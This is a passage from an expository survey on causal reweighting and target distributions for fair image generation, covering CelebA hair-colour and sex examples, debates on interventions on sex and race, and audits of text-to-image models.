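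Suppose half the blond men and none of the brown-haired men have some feature. The 9,000 weighted images then estimate how common the feature is in the target about as precisely as 3,400 random draws from the target would. If instead half the brown-haired men and none of the blond men have it, the images are about as precise as 15,600 random draws. This number can exceed 9,000 because the weighted sample is exactly 30% blond, while the share in a random sample would vary.

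The weights can become much more extreme when the trait is continuous. The table shows the logistic rule applied to 20,000 coloured digits, about 10,000 of them sixes. In the target, 1,000 of every 10,000 sixes would be in the bluest tenth of the colour scale.

| Slope w | TV between the sixes' colours and the population's | Largest weight | Effective number of sixes | Observed sixes in the bluest tenth |
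|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.6 | 9,800 | 780 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 13 | 5,800 | 190 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 149 | 1,300 | 23 |

When w rises from 5 to 10, the difference in colours grows by less than half, but the largest weight grows more than elevenfold and the effective number of sixes falls by more than three quarters. The size of the difference is therefore a poor predictor of how hard it is to remove.

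Even when the true propensities are not exactly 0 or 1, estimates from a finite sample can come very close to those values, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that this makes weighted estimates unstable. At w=10, the true propensity of the bluest sixes is 0.0067. An estimate of 0.003 would be off by less than half a percentage point but would raise the weight from 149 to 333.

Methods that don't rely on weights alone can work better. *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* reports tests in which the corrected digits were only slightly further from the target at w=10 than at w=1. This is probably a favourable case, because a model can learn the shape of a 6 from the red 6s and the effect of colour from the other digit. Assuming that blond men differ from brown-haired men only in hair colour would be riskier.

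Overlap also tends to weaken as X includes more traits. Yet adjusting for more traits usually makes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more plausible, a conflict that D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*. Suppose men and women are equally numerous and ten independent traits are each twice as common among men. Somebody with all ten traits is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to be a man as a woman, so a woman with all ten would get a weight of 1,025. Collecting more images would provide more such women but would not lower their weight.

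D'Amour and colleagues prove that if all propensities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, the average difference between the groups' mean traits must become small as the number of traits grows, so the groups must be nearly balanced on most traits. Photographs of men and women are unlikely to be this balanced if X includes dozens of traits such as makeup, beards and hair length.

### Empty cells

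If a cell is empty, no weight can correct the proportions. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) gives the example of a program that some tertiary hospitals used but no other hospitals did. The program made no difference among the tertiary hospitals. The other hospitals include no users to compare with non-users, so the result holds for all hospitals only if the program would have had the same effect everywhere.

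Suppose the 600 blond men were missing from the CelebA test and the target still required 30% of the men to be blond. The data would determine the other 70% of the target but would not constrain the blond 30%. If 40% of the brown-haired men smile, they contribute 0.7 × 40% = 28% to the share of smiling men in the target. The total could range from 28%, if no blond man smiles, to 58%, if all of them do. A larger dataset with the same gap would estimate the 28% more precisely, but the range would still be 30 percentage points wide.

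An empty cell does less harm when the target gives it little probability. CelebA has no women with mustaches, but they would make up only 4% of the target for women, so the data still determine the other 96%.

An extra assumption can narrow the range. If the shares of blond and brown-haired men who smile differ by at most 5 percentage points, then between 38.5% and 41.5% of the men in the target smile. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) develops a similar method for average outcomes. The method assumes a limit on how fast average outcomes can change as the treatment and the other traits change, and reports the range of answers consistent with that limit and the data. The result is only as reliable as the assumed limit, which cannot be confirmed because the relevant data are missing.

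It also matters why a cell is empty. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) distinguishes structural violations of overlap, in which a combination is impossible, from practical ones, in which it is possible but rare in the sample. A random sample of 100 people with the proportions of the CelebA test set would include three blond men on average, but has about a 5% chance of including none. In the practical case, a large enough sample could still determine the answer, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) explains. More data does not help if the combination can't occur.

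In both cases, a model trained on the existing images has to extrapolate, as CausalGAN did for women with mustaches. Convincing images of blond men are not evidence that the model generates them with the right mix of faces, ages or expressions.

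## When the target is an intervention on sex or race, and when it is a reweighting

In the hair-colour example, the formula always gives a set of women, 30% of whom are blond. An intervention that set everyone's sex to female might give a different share. Whether it does depends on why women in the training set are blond more often than men, and at least three causal graphs could explain the same 20,000 images. In all of them, sex (A) and hair colour (X) both influence the picture, but the connection between A and X differs.

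| Connection between sex and hair colour | Blond share under do(A=female) |
|---|---|
| Hair colour influences sex (X → A) | 30% |
| Sex influences hair colour (A → X) | 49.1% |
| Neither influences the other, but both affect who gets photographed | the share in the wider population |

### Hair colour as a confounder

If hair colour influences sex, it is a confounder, and do(A=female) deletes the arrow from hair colour to sex. The intervention doesn't change anyone's hair colour, so the blond share stays at its overall value of 30%, and the formula gives the result of the intervention.

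This graph is strange if taken literally, because blond hair does not cause a person to be a woman. A common cause of hair color and sex is more believable and leads to the same share of blond people. Suppose several common causes, including age, produce the association. Setting people's sex changes neither their age nor their hair color, so 30% are still blond.

But age is also visible in a picture, so the formula can give the right mix of hair colours and still give the wrong share of young people. If 80% of the blond women, 60% of the brown-haired women and 50% of the men are young, then 70% of the women and 61% of all the people are young. The intervention would give 61%. With only hair colour in X, the formula gives 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%. Reaching 61% would require adding age to X.

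### Hair colour as a mediator

Women may be blond more often because custom encourages them to dye their hair. If so, hair colour is a mediator, because sex influences it and it affects the picture. Sex has no causes in this graph, so do(A=female) removes no arrows and gives the same result as selecting the women. If everyone were a woman and dyed her hair as women do now, 49.1% would be blond.

The formula's 30% describes a joint intervention in this case. It sets everyone's sex to female and also assigns hair colour by a lottery with a 30% chance of blond:

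Σₓ P(Y | do(A=a, X=x)) × P(X=x)

Kocaoglu and colleagues describe the same difference for mustaches. If the causal graph has an arrow from gender to mustache, setting gender to female should produce only women without mustaches. A graph with no arrows between the labels would produce some women with mustaches, because the mustache label would keep its usual frequency. They point out that using such a graph amounts to intervening on a label while ignoring its effects on other labels.

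This choice can change the result of an audit. Suppose the face-recognition program that fails on 4% of brown-haired women and 14% of blond women fails at the same rates on men with the same hair colours. If sex influences hair colour, the failure rate is 8.9% under do(A=female) and 4.7% under do(A=male), so sex has an effect of 4.2 percentage points, all of it through hair colour. Under the joint intervention, the rate is 7.0% for both sexes, so the effect is zero. Both calculations are correct, but an auditor who reports only the second will miss that the program fails almost twice as often on women as on men.

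Even the joint intervention requires that, among people of the same sex, nothing else connect hair colour with the rest of the picture. Suppose 70% of blond women and 50% of brown-haired women in the training set wear heavy makeup, because women who like blond hair also tend to like heavy makeup. About 60% of all the women then wear it. If a hairdresser dyed some of the blond women's hair brown, until only 30% of the women were blond, about 60% would still wear heavy makeup. The formula instead gives more weight to the originally brown-haired women, who wear heavy makeup less often, so the figure falls to 56%.

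### Selection into the dataset

Sex and hair colour could also be unrelated in the world and become associated only through the choice of photographs. Suppose half of all people are women and 20% of each sex is blond. A dataset would then have the same proportions as the training set if blond women had a 27% chance of being included, brown-haired women 7%, blond men 3% and brown-haired men 10.5%.

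Setting everyone's sex to female would leave 20% of the people in this world blond. If photographers then collected a new dataset with the same preferences, its blond share would be

(0.2 × 0.27) / (0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.07) = 0.491.

The formula gives 30% rather than either of these numbers. That 30% is the hair-colour mix of the original dataset, which partly reflects the photographers' preferences. Finding the 20% requires information from outside the dataset.

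In the full CelebA dataset, dyeing and the selection of celebrities probably both play a part. More labels of the same kind would not show how much each contributes, because all three graphs can fit the same proportions.

### What the researchers say about their target

Dance and colleagues use one formula for two purposes. In a medical study, A might be a drug and X the patient characteristics that influenced who received it. Under the usual assumptions, the formula gives the outcomes if everyone took the drug. For images, they acknowledge that the causal relationship between X and A may be unclear, or that X may leave out some confounders. They still use the formula because they want to stop hair colour from varying with the requested sex. It gives them the distribution they want, but they note that an actual intervention on A might produce a different one.

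They nevertheless call it a counterfactual distribution in both settings. The term is standard in the statistics of treatment effects, but here it makes the claim about faces sound stronger than it is.

*Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* has a similar mismatch. Its main text calls the CelebA target an interventional law, and its theory treats X as coming before A. But an appendix describes the task as "population-level post-stratification within a sex group", not "a literal intervention on sex".

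The two descriptions are compatible because the experimenters generated the training set with a sampling procedure of their own. As they specify it, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose blond hair with probability 0.3 and brown hair otherwise.
2. Choose the label male with probability 0.1 if the hair is blond and 0.6 if it is brown.
3. Pick a photograph at random from the cell with that hair colour and sex.

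Replacing the second step with "choose female" is an intervention on this procedure. The first step is unaffected, so 30% of the photographs show blond women. There is no unmeasured confounding, because the choice of photograph depends only on the two labels. The benchmark therefore has a true do-distribution, whatever causes people's hair colour in real life.

However, this intervention changes which photograph the procedure picks, not anyone's sex. If the procedure has chosen blond hair and the label male, replacing "male" with "female" makes it pick a photograph of a different person, a blond woman. The experimenters also chose the order of the steps. They could have chosen the label female first, with probability 0.55, and then blond hair, with probability 0.491. With corresponding probabilities for men, the training set would have the same proportions, but setting sex to female would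 give 49.1% blonds. A model that does well on the benchmark has learned the target for the experimenters' procedure, but this doesn't show that it has learned how sex affects people's appearance.

### Can sex or race be a cause?

Some statisticians doubt that an intervention on a person's sex or race means anything. The best-known sceptic, Paul Holland, limited causes in 1986 to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments" (quoted in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*). *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) gives this view as a slogan, "No causation without manipulation."

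A causal effect compares what would happen to the same person under two treatments. A photographer can ask someone to smile and then to look serious. It is much less clear what it would mean to expose someone to being a man and then to being a woman. Different chromosomes at conception, different hormones at puberty and a different upbringing would all lead to different photographs, and "if she were a man" does not specify which of these to change.

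Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, still gives race an important role in causal studies, where it can help explain how the effect of something else varies between groups. If dyeing people's hair blond raises a program's failure rate from 4% to 14% for women, but only from 4% to 6% for men, the dye is the cause and its effect varies by sex.

Requiring a possible manipulation may be too strict. In a blog post, *Causation and Manipulation*, James Greiner points out that nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, though hardly anyone has specified how an experimenter would make people smoke. The method presumably wouldn't matter much, and a detailed procedure isn't needed when all the plausible ones have similar results. But people start and stop smoking, and the different ways of changing someone's sex would not produce similar photographs.

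Judea Pearl rejects the restriction altogether. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018), he observes that gender and race have consequences even though they don't fit an experimental idea of causation. In a similar dispute about obesity, he opposes the view, as he describes it, that researchers should attribute the harm to things people can change, such as soda consumption. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019), the do-operator stands for an ideal intervention. This intervention is useful, and claims about it are testable, because it carries information about the effects of actions people can take.

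For example, suppose 20% of people would get a disease if everyone were obese and 10% if nobody were. A soda tax lowers the share of obese people from 40% to 30%. If the tax affects the disease only through obesity, and nothing confounds the relationship, the disease rate should fall from 14% to 13%. A trial of the tax could test this prediction, even though nobody can set a person's weight directly.

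This defence works best when some practical action operates through the variable. It is hard to think of an action that would change people's photographs only by changing their sex. Even if Pearl is right that the do-operator can be applied to sex as it can to any other variable, the operator still needs a causal graph, and the examples above gave 30%, 49.1% and 20% for the same request.

Such disagreements also affect definitions of fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) objects that researchers often leave the assumptions behind such comparisons unstated, and offers principles for stating them, meant to help researchers whichever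 philosophical account of counterfactuals they prefer.

A full statement of the CelebA target might be "women with the training set's mix of hair colours, and with all other traits as common as they are among women with the same hair colour". Stated this way, the target clearly doesn't require changing anyone's sex. Writing down a causal graph for sex makes its assumptions clear, but they can still be false, and the graph provides no evidence for its arrows.

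### Changing what somebody perceives

Researchers can study discrimination without changing anyone's sex or race by treating a decision-maker's perception of it as the treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann associate this approach with Greiner and Donald Rubin, among others. In their example, a prosecutor reads a file and decides whether to bring charges. A researcher could vary whether the file leads the prosecutor to believe that the suspect is black or white and keep everything else in it the same. The researcher can assign the versions at random, which satisfies Holland's requirement.

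The approach also seems to suit discrimination law. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on sex discrimination in employment, in which the Court said that the legal test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

In *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’*, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow make the related argument that researchers should separate race into elements, some of which can change even if race as a whole cannot. One of their two designs measures the effect of exposing someone to a racial cue. The other uses differences within a racial group to measure the effect of one manipulable element.

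Dash and colleagues edited CelebA faces to test a program that classifies people as attractive or unattractive, though they did not present the experiment as a study of race. Giving people black hair changed the classification of 10% of the faces, and 59% of those changes were from unattractive to attractive. Giving them both black hair and pale skin changed the classification of 18%, and 94% of those changes were in that direction. Pale skin therefore strongly affected the program's classifications. Because this conclusion concerns only one element of race, it doesn't depend on what it would mean to change a person's race, but it also doesn't cover the other elements.

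Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceptions are harder to separate than these designs suggest. They cite studies in which names that people associate with black Americans also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. Suppose a researcher holds the criminal record constant to isolate the effect of perceived race. The researcher either assumes that perceiving somebody as black involves no beliefs about crime, which the studies contradict, or removes part of the effect they want to measure.

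The main illustration is an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows its members a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, either with warts and a pointed hat or without them. Viewers who see the warts and hat will perceive a witch casting a spell with a wand, while the others will perceive a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. Keeping the stick the same therefore doesn't ensure that people perceive the same thing. Hair colour could work the same way if viewers take blond hair for granted on a woman but assume that a blond man has dyed his.

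One reply is to define the treatment as the cue itself. If an experimenter assigns pointed hats at random, the effect of the hat is well defined regardless of what viewers infer from it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this as a legitimate study but distinguish it from a study of perceiving witches. They ask researchers who test for discrimination to state and defend a theory of what race is and a view of what counts as fair treatment, but they do not claim that such tests are impossible. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* holds that causal talk about race makes sense in some cases and is problematic in others, and that well-designed experiments can still detect at least some kinds of discrimination.

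### Traits that are part of being a woman

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make the more radical objection that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. A causal graph instead treats sex as a trait that women share and that produces these effects.

The power to sentence people is part of being a judge, so an experiment that appointed people as judges without giving them this power would not isolate "the effect of being a judge". If expectations about clothes, work and appearance are similarly part of being a woman, no intervention could make somebody a woman while leaving all of them unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest asking instead how the social meaning of the group would change if these features did.

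The objection is much stronger for some traits than for others. Few people would say that blond hair is part of what it means to be a woman, but skirts and makeup are more plausible candidates. A defender of causal graphs can reply that many women wear no makeup, so sex and makeup must be separate variables. This reply is incomplete, because people may still expect a woman without makeup to wear it and judge her by that expectation.

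Reweighting only needs enough pictures of women with and without makeup, whether or not sex and makeup are separable causes. But if X includes many traits that are part of being a woman in a given society, reweighting may produce an unusual selection of women, and we would learn little about how that society treats the two sexes by comparing it with a similar selection of men.

### What the CelebA label can and cannot rescue

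The target cannot describe an intervention on perceived sex, which is all that CelebA's Male label records. Such an intervention would avoid the difficulty of changing a person's actual sex, but annotators chose each label by looking at a finished photograph, so the arrow runs from the picture to the label, and changing the label would not change the picture. If someone relabelled the whole training set as female, 30% of the pictures would still show blond people, and 45% would still show people whom the annotators had perceived as men. The formula instead gives a set in which the annotators perceived everyone as a woman.

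An experimenter could instead intervene before the photograph is taken, for instance by changing people's clothes and hairstyles so that viewers perceive them all as women. That would change the pictures, but the formula would still give the wrong result. Among people with the same hair colour, those whom annotators perceive as women differ in face shape from those they perceive as men. Face shape influences the label and is visible in the picture, so it remains a confounder after adjusting for hair colour.

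Dash and colleagues generated counterfactual images for most CelebA labels but left out Male, because inconsistent social perceptions of gender make it difficult to define a causal graph without bias.

The argument from perception does work if the outcome is a decision someone makes after seeing the picture. Suppose an experimenter randomly shows each viewer a face from either the target for women or the target for men and asks for a rating. The difference between the average ratings is a causal effect of showing a face from one target instead of the other.

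This effect is harder to interpret because the sets are matched only on hair colour. Suppose 56% of the women in the target and none of the men wear heavy makeup. If viewers add one point for makeup and otherwise ignore sex, the women will score 0.56 points higher on average. That difference counts as an effect of perceived sex only if makeup is part of perceiving someone as a woman, and random assignment cannot establish whether it is.

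### Intervening on hair colour instead

The target can also have a causal meaning without any intervention on sex. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a similar approach to race in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014). Under suitable assumptions, they interpret the difference between racial groups that remains after adjusting for childhood socioeconomic status as the inequality that would remain if that status had the same distribution in each group. The hypothetical intervention is on childhood circumstances, which policies can change. They also discuss interpreting the effect of race as the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context, which requires much stronger assumptions.

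For CelebA, the corresponding intervention would be to dye people's hair until 30% of each sex was blond. In the face-recognition example, this would reduce the gap between women's and men's failure rates from 4.2 percentage points to zero if hair colour itself causes the failures. If the program fails because of makeup that blond women wear more often, reweighting the photographs would still change the measured failure rate, but dyeing people's hair would not.

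## Which proportions of the other attributes to hold fixed

Reweighting photographs and dyeing people's hair both require a target share of blond people. The examples so far have mostly used 30%, the share in the training set. But the formula works with any P(X), and the data do not determine which one is right.

### Four choices for hair colour

The table compares four choices. In the hypothetical outside survey, 20% of people with blond or brown hair are blond. The last two columns show the failure rates of a face-recognition program that fails on 4% of brown-haired women, 14% of blond women and 7% of men with either hair colour.

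| Proportions held fixed | Blond women | Blond men | Failures, women | Failures, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | 49.1% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 7.0% |
| The whole training set's | 30% | 30% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| An outside survey's | 20% | 20% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

The program works worse for women, equally well for both sexes, or worse for men, depending on the row. An auditor can avoid the choice by reporting each cell separately, but then has no single comparison between women and men.

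If each group keeps its own proportions of the other attributes, the target is the observed distribution. A model that matches it reproduces the associations in its data, which doesn't make it fair. This target is still useful for checking whether a model exaggerates those associations.

Using the whole training set's proportions for both sexes supports the claim that hair colour does not depend on the requested sex. It also leaves the total share of blond people unchanged if the mix of women and men stays the same. However, these proportions depend on how many women and men the dataset contains, so the larger group has more influence on the target for both sexes. If 80% of the people were women and the hair colours within each sex stayed the same, 41% of people would be blond instead of 30%.

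Equal proportions make both hair colours equally visible, and a test set built this way measures performance on blond and brown-haired people about equally well. But they don't represent any particular population, and they depend on the list of categories. Splitting brown hair into light and dark would lower the blond share from a half to a third. Equal proportions also rely heavily on the 600 blond men in the training set. Each would get 14 times the weight of a brown-haired man, and the effective sample size for men would be about 2,200, compared with 4,800 for the 30% target.

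Proportions from an outside source, such as a survey, can support the claim that the images resemble a stated population. But surveys often report each trait separately, and combining the results requires an assumption about how the traits are related. In one test in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a language model writes descriptions of people for an image generator. The instructions give US Census shares for gender and race, an average height of 169 cm, and seven equally likely coat colours, and they require the model to choose each attribute independently. If it did so perfectly, men and women would be equally tall on average. Independence seems harmless for coat colour, but for height it removes a real difference. Using survey data that reports height separately for each sex would preserve that difference.

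Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) survey research on text-to-image models in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and distinguish targets of equal shares from targets that mirror real-world statistics. They find that researchers have left precise targets of this kind "largely undefended" and ask researchers to explain their choice. They also recommend stating how large a deviation is acceptable, because otherwise any reduction in a gap can pass for fairness. Most of the targets they discuss concern how many women or dark-skinned people appear, rather than how those people look.

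### The share of women and the appearance of women

Suppose a model returns 1,000 images of firefighters, half of them women. If 245 of the women and 33 of the men are blond, the sexes are balanced, but a much larger share of the women are blond. Another model returns 100 women and 900 men, and 30 of the women and 270 of the men are blond. It under-represents women, but 30% of each sex is blond. The first model has the desired P(A) and the second has the desired P(X | A), and changing one need not change the other.

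Common fairness measures depend only on the proportions of the groups. The Fairness Score in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one group appears. A generator that matched the proportions in the hair-colour training set, which is 55% women, would score 0.9 for sex. Balancing the sexes would raise the score to 1 without changing the share of blonds among the women.

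*Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates the two aims, for models that users can query but not modify. The method first draws a list of desired attributes, such as "woman, man, man", from the target distribution. It then requests images until it has enough to fill the list, and picks at random among those with the right attribute. This changes the share of women but deliberately preserves the distribution of images within each sex, so 49.1% of the women would still be blond.

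The same method can correct both if each combination of sex and hair colour counts as a separate attribute. This requires more images. For a single returned image, the expected number of requests is the sum of each attribute's target share divided by its share in the model's output. If the model copies the training set, balancing only the sexes takes 0.5/0.55 + 0.5/0.45 = 2.0 requests. Balancing the sexes and also making 30% of each sex blond takes

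0.35/0.28 + 0.15/0.27 + 0.35/0.42 + 0.15/0.03 = 7.6 requests.

For large batches, the number of images generated for each one kept approaches the largest of these ratios, which is 1.1 in the first case and 5 in the second. The 5 comes from blond men, who make up 3% of the output but 15% of the target.

A balanced collection of headshots can have the right share of older Asian women even if nearly all of these women look alike. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated headshots of medical workers in 16 equally common classes, defined by gender, age group and race. They then compared pairs of faces with a face-recognition network, counting every image as a different person. For the image model HiDream, the network classified 94.7% of pairs from the same class as the same person. The rate was 83.0% for Qwen and 3.7% for Flux.

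Making two groups equally varied is also not enough. A model that gave everybody brown hair would remove the difference in hair color between women and men, but it would miss every target in the table. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) reports a similar problem with objects. Simple debiasing prompts reduced the differences between demographic groups but made the images within each group less diverse.

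### What happens when a user types "a woman"

Typing "a woman" is an intervention on the prompt, because the user sets the model's input from outside. But the model has learned which pictures tend to go with such words. If the women in its captioned training images are more often blond than the men, the women it generates will be too. Changing "a man" to "a woman" in the prompt causes the difference in hair color in the generated images, but this is not evidence that being a woman makes people blond.

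Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, call this problem spurious causality. The requested label and the sensitive attribute are only correlated in the data, but changing the label in the generator changes how often the attribute appears. This effect on the images is real, but users may draw a spurious conclusion about people from it.

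Their main experiment uses CelebA in the opposite direction from the examples above, requesting blond hair and counting the men. The table gives a classifier's estimates of the shares among blond people.

| Trait | Training data | Ordinary conditional GAN | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 5.85% | 3.97% | 6.13% |
| Eyeglasses | 1.85% | 0.88% | 1.90% |
| No lipstick | 17.61% | 11.04% | 16.34% |

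The ordinary GAN made all three rare traits rarer. The effect was much stronger for coloured digits, where the rarer colour fell from 20% of the training images to 0.16% of the generated ones. Requesting a label can therefore give a more stereotyped set of images than selecting the real images with that label.

Nam and colleagues allow two targets: the proportions in the data or a "fair" distribution that the user specifies. The results in the last column use the first. In another version, they used 4,000 images labelled by sex and aimed for 50% men among blond people. The classifier counted 47.1% men in the generated images, practically the same as in the reference images, which were half male. With a target of 30%, it counted 25.7% in the generated images and 28.6% in the reference images. These tests correct the share of men among blond people only. Removing the association between sex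 and hair colour altogether would require the same share among people with other hair colours.

A user can also apply the adjustment formula by hand, asking for "a woman with blond hair" in 30% of prompts and "a woman with brown hair" in the other 70%. If the images match the prompts, hair colours will appear in the right proportions, but traits the prompt doesn't mention can still depend on its wording. In tests on faces and brain scans, *Causal-Adapter* found text prompts inadequate for changing one attribute without affecting others.

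Images don't always match the prompt either. When Jiang and colleagues asked HiDream for a medical worker without specifying demographic traits, 1,000 images covered only three of the 16 demographic classes, all young women. Asking for a random class raised this to five. Naming the class in each prompt produced all 16, and 97.4% of the images matched the request. But when the prompt specified the make-up of a group of three people, only 21.9% of the images matched.

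### How text-to-image methods choose a target

Fair Diffusion was an early attempt to let users set the proportions. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) first compared Stable Diffusion's images of about 150 occupations with 1.8 million images from its training data. The gender imbalance was larger in the generated images for 56% of the occupations, about the same for 22% and smaller for the other 22%.

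Fair Diffusion adds a second instruction to a prompt such as "a photo of a firefighter", randomly steering each image towards a female or a male appearance. Equal probabilities should give about half women, and changing the probabilities should change that share. Friedrich and colleagues aimed for half in their experiments but acknowledge that fairness has no universal definition.

Random choices can give uneven results in small batches. Even if the steering always works, ten images will include exactly five women only about a quarter of the time. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps a record of earlier images for similar prompts. If most of the programmers so far have been men, it steers the next one towards a female appearance.

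However, correcting the proportions this way makes the images depend on one another, which can matter in an audit. If 50 images are drawn independently from 16 equally common classes, an average of 6.25% of pairs share a class. Balancing 50 images as evenly as possible puts three or four in each class, so 4.4% of pairs share one. In the face-recognition test on HiDream's headshots, such balancing lowered the false-match rate from 6.4% to 4.7%, even though the faces came from the same model. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep the random variation that *FairGen* is designed to remove.

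Kang and colleagues call the definition of a fair distribution "out of scope", arguing that some users may want equal shares while others want the shares found in society. They tested six target shares of men, from 0% to 100%, and *FairGen* had the lowest bias score at every one. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the scores don't fit the paper's definition of bias as the absolute difference between actual and target shares. With a target of 50%, that difference cannot exceed 0.5, but unmodified Stable Diffusion 2 scores 0.734 for gender.

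More recent methods also leave the choice to the user. Jiang and colleagues take no position on which target is desirable. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets users choose equal shares, the statistics of a region or their own numbers, and a language model then rewrites the prompt for each group. Most of the experiments default to global statistics where they exist. Users can also ask for "demographically neutral" images, but the system still needs a target for these and uses equal shares unless the user changes them.

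The right target can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) tests whether models add demographic traits where they are inappropriate and whether they show too little diversity where it would be appropriate. Most models avoided the first error but made the second. Having a language model choose suitable attributes for each context improved diversity.

This flexibility makes a low error score less informative. The score shows the model came close to the requested shares, but someone still has to justify those shares and check the traits the target leaves out.

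### Audits of recent models

Many audits use prompts that leave gender and race open. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) analyzed 3,200 images that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 generated from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people in each model's images appeared white. Gemini's images showed mostly women, and GPT's showed mostly men. Such results measure how often each group appears, so they would not reveal a model that returned equal numbers of women and men but depicted them differently.

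An audit of differences within groups has to fix the gender in the prompt. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 occupations, from electricians to hairdressers, in four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ. Each model generated 50 pairs of images per occupation. The two prompts in a pair differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and both images started from the same random noise, so that word caused any difference between them.

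A vision-language model described each image without naming the person's gender. The researchers listed visual features from these descriptions before comparing women and men, so the size of a gender gap could not affect which features they chose. The model then answered a yes-or-no question about each feature, and separate programs measured posture and estimated age.

The unmodified models showed the requested gender in 97.4–100% of the images, so asking for women in half the prompts would make close to half the people shown women. But the women were shown doing the job less often than the men, and were more often idle or posing for the camera. They also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average. In three of the models, the age gap was larger for better-paid occupations.

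Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the test with portrait prompts that named no occupation, to separate the effect of occupation from that of gender alone. The women looked younger even in these portraits, but the gaps in activity and head position appeared only when the prompt named a job. A target for posture might therefore have to differ between portraits and pictures of people at work.

The audit counts long hair, beards and makeup as signs that the model has followed the request rather than as bias, and tracks them separately. This is a choice about which traits belong in X. Someone who thinks that a request for a woman should not imply makeup would include makeup in X and find a larger gap.

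The researchers also tried to reduce the differences with Fair Diffusion, using the features their audit had found. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, it still showed the requested gender in 95% of the images, but the occupation-specific gaps in posture, activity and objects grew to 129% of their original size. It had reversed some stereotypes instead of removing them. A simpler score made the result look almost perfect because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. The remaining gaps were 105% of their original size on FLUX.1, 88% on PixArt-Σ and 71% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

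*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) tested three models, including Imagen-4 Fast and Flux Schnell. In all three, images of people a classifier labelled as Black resembled one another more than images within other racial groups did. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters judged generated images of women, men and non-binary people. The women from neutral prompts had the lightest skin tones.

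Changing the scene may not remove such associations. For *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026), four models generated 66,240 images of people in 92 roles, some in settings unrelated to the role. Demographic traits, clothing and tools often stayed the same. Three of the models showed every dancer as a woman, whatever the setting.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction that sets its own proportions of the other attributes. It averages the model's predictions for a man and a woman during the early steps of generation, which largely determine the layout, and then uses only the prediction for the requested gender. This removed 58–72% of the occupation-specific gap but only 29–40% of the age gap.

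Averaging the predictions corresponds to multiplying the two probability distributions and taking the square root, so it favours layouts that are plausible for both sexes. If the same rule applied directly to hair colour, the blond share would be proportional to √(0.491 × 0.067) = 0.18 and the brown share to √(0.509 × 0.933) = 0.69. About 21% of each sex would then be blond, compared with 28% if the women's and men's shares were simply averaged.

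## How models are trained to sample from the target

Whichever proportions a user chooses, a model still has to learn them, and the target has no training images of its own. If it did, training would be routine. A generative model has a loss ℓ(θ, y), a number that is low when the model with parameters θ handles the picture y well. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over n pictures as low as possible:

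R*(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, Yᵢ*)

*DoubleGen* calls this ideal procedure OracleGen because it would require pictures Yᵢ* drawn from the target. In practice, training has to replace R* with a quantity computed from observed pictures.

For hair colour alone, a user could discard pictures until the proportions are right. But keeping all 600 blond men would leave room for only 1,400 brown-haired men, which means discarding 7,000 of the 9,000 pictures of men. This method doesn't work with many traits. The face experiment in *DoubleGen* adjusts for 31 yes-or-no labels, which have more than two billion possible combinations, so almost all combinations have no pictures.

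### Plug-in sampling

A plug-in sampler follows the adjustment formula literally. One first trains a conditional generator for P(Y | X=x, A=a), called the outcome model, on a training set with labels for A and X. To generate an image of a woman from the target, one picks a random person from the whole training set, man or woman, and has the outcome model generate a woman with that person's hair colour.

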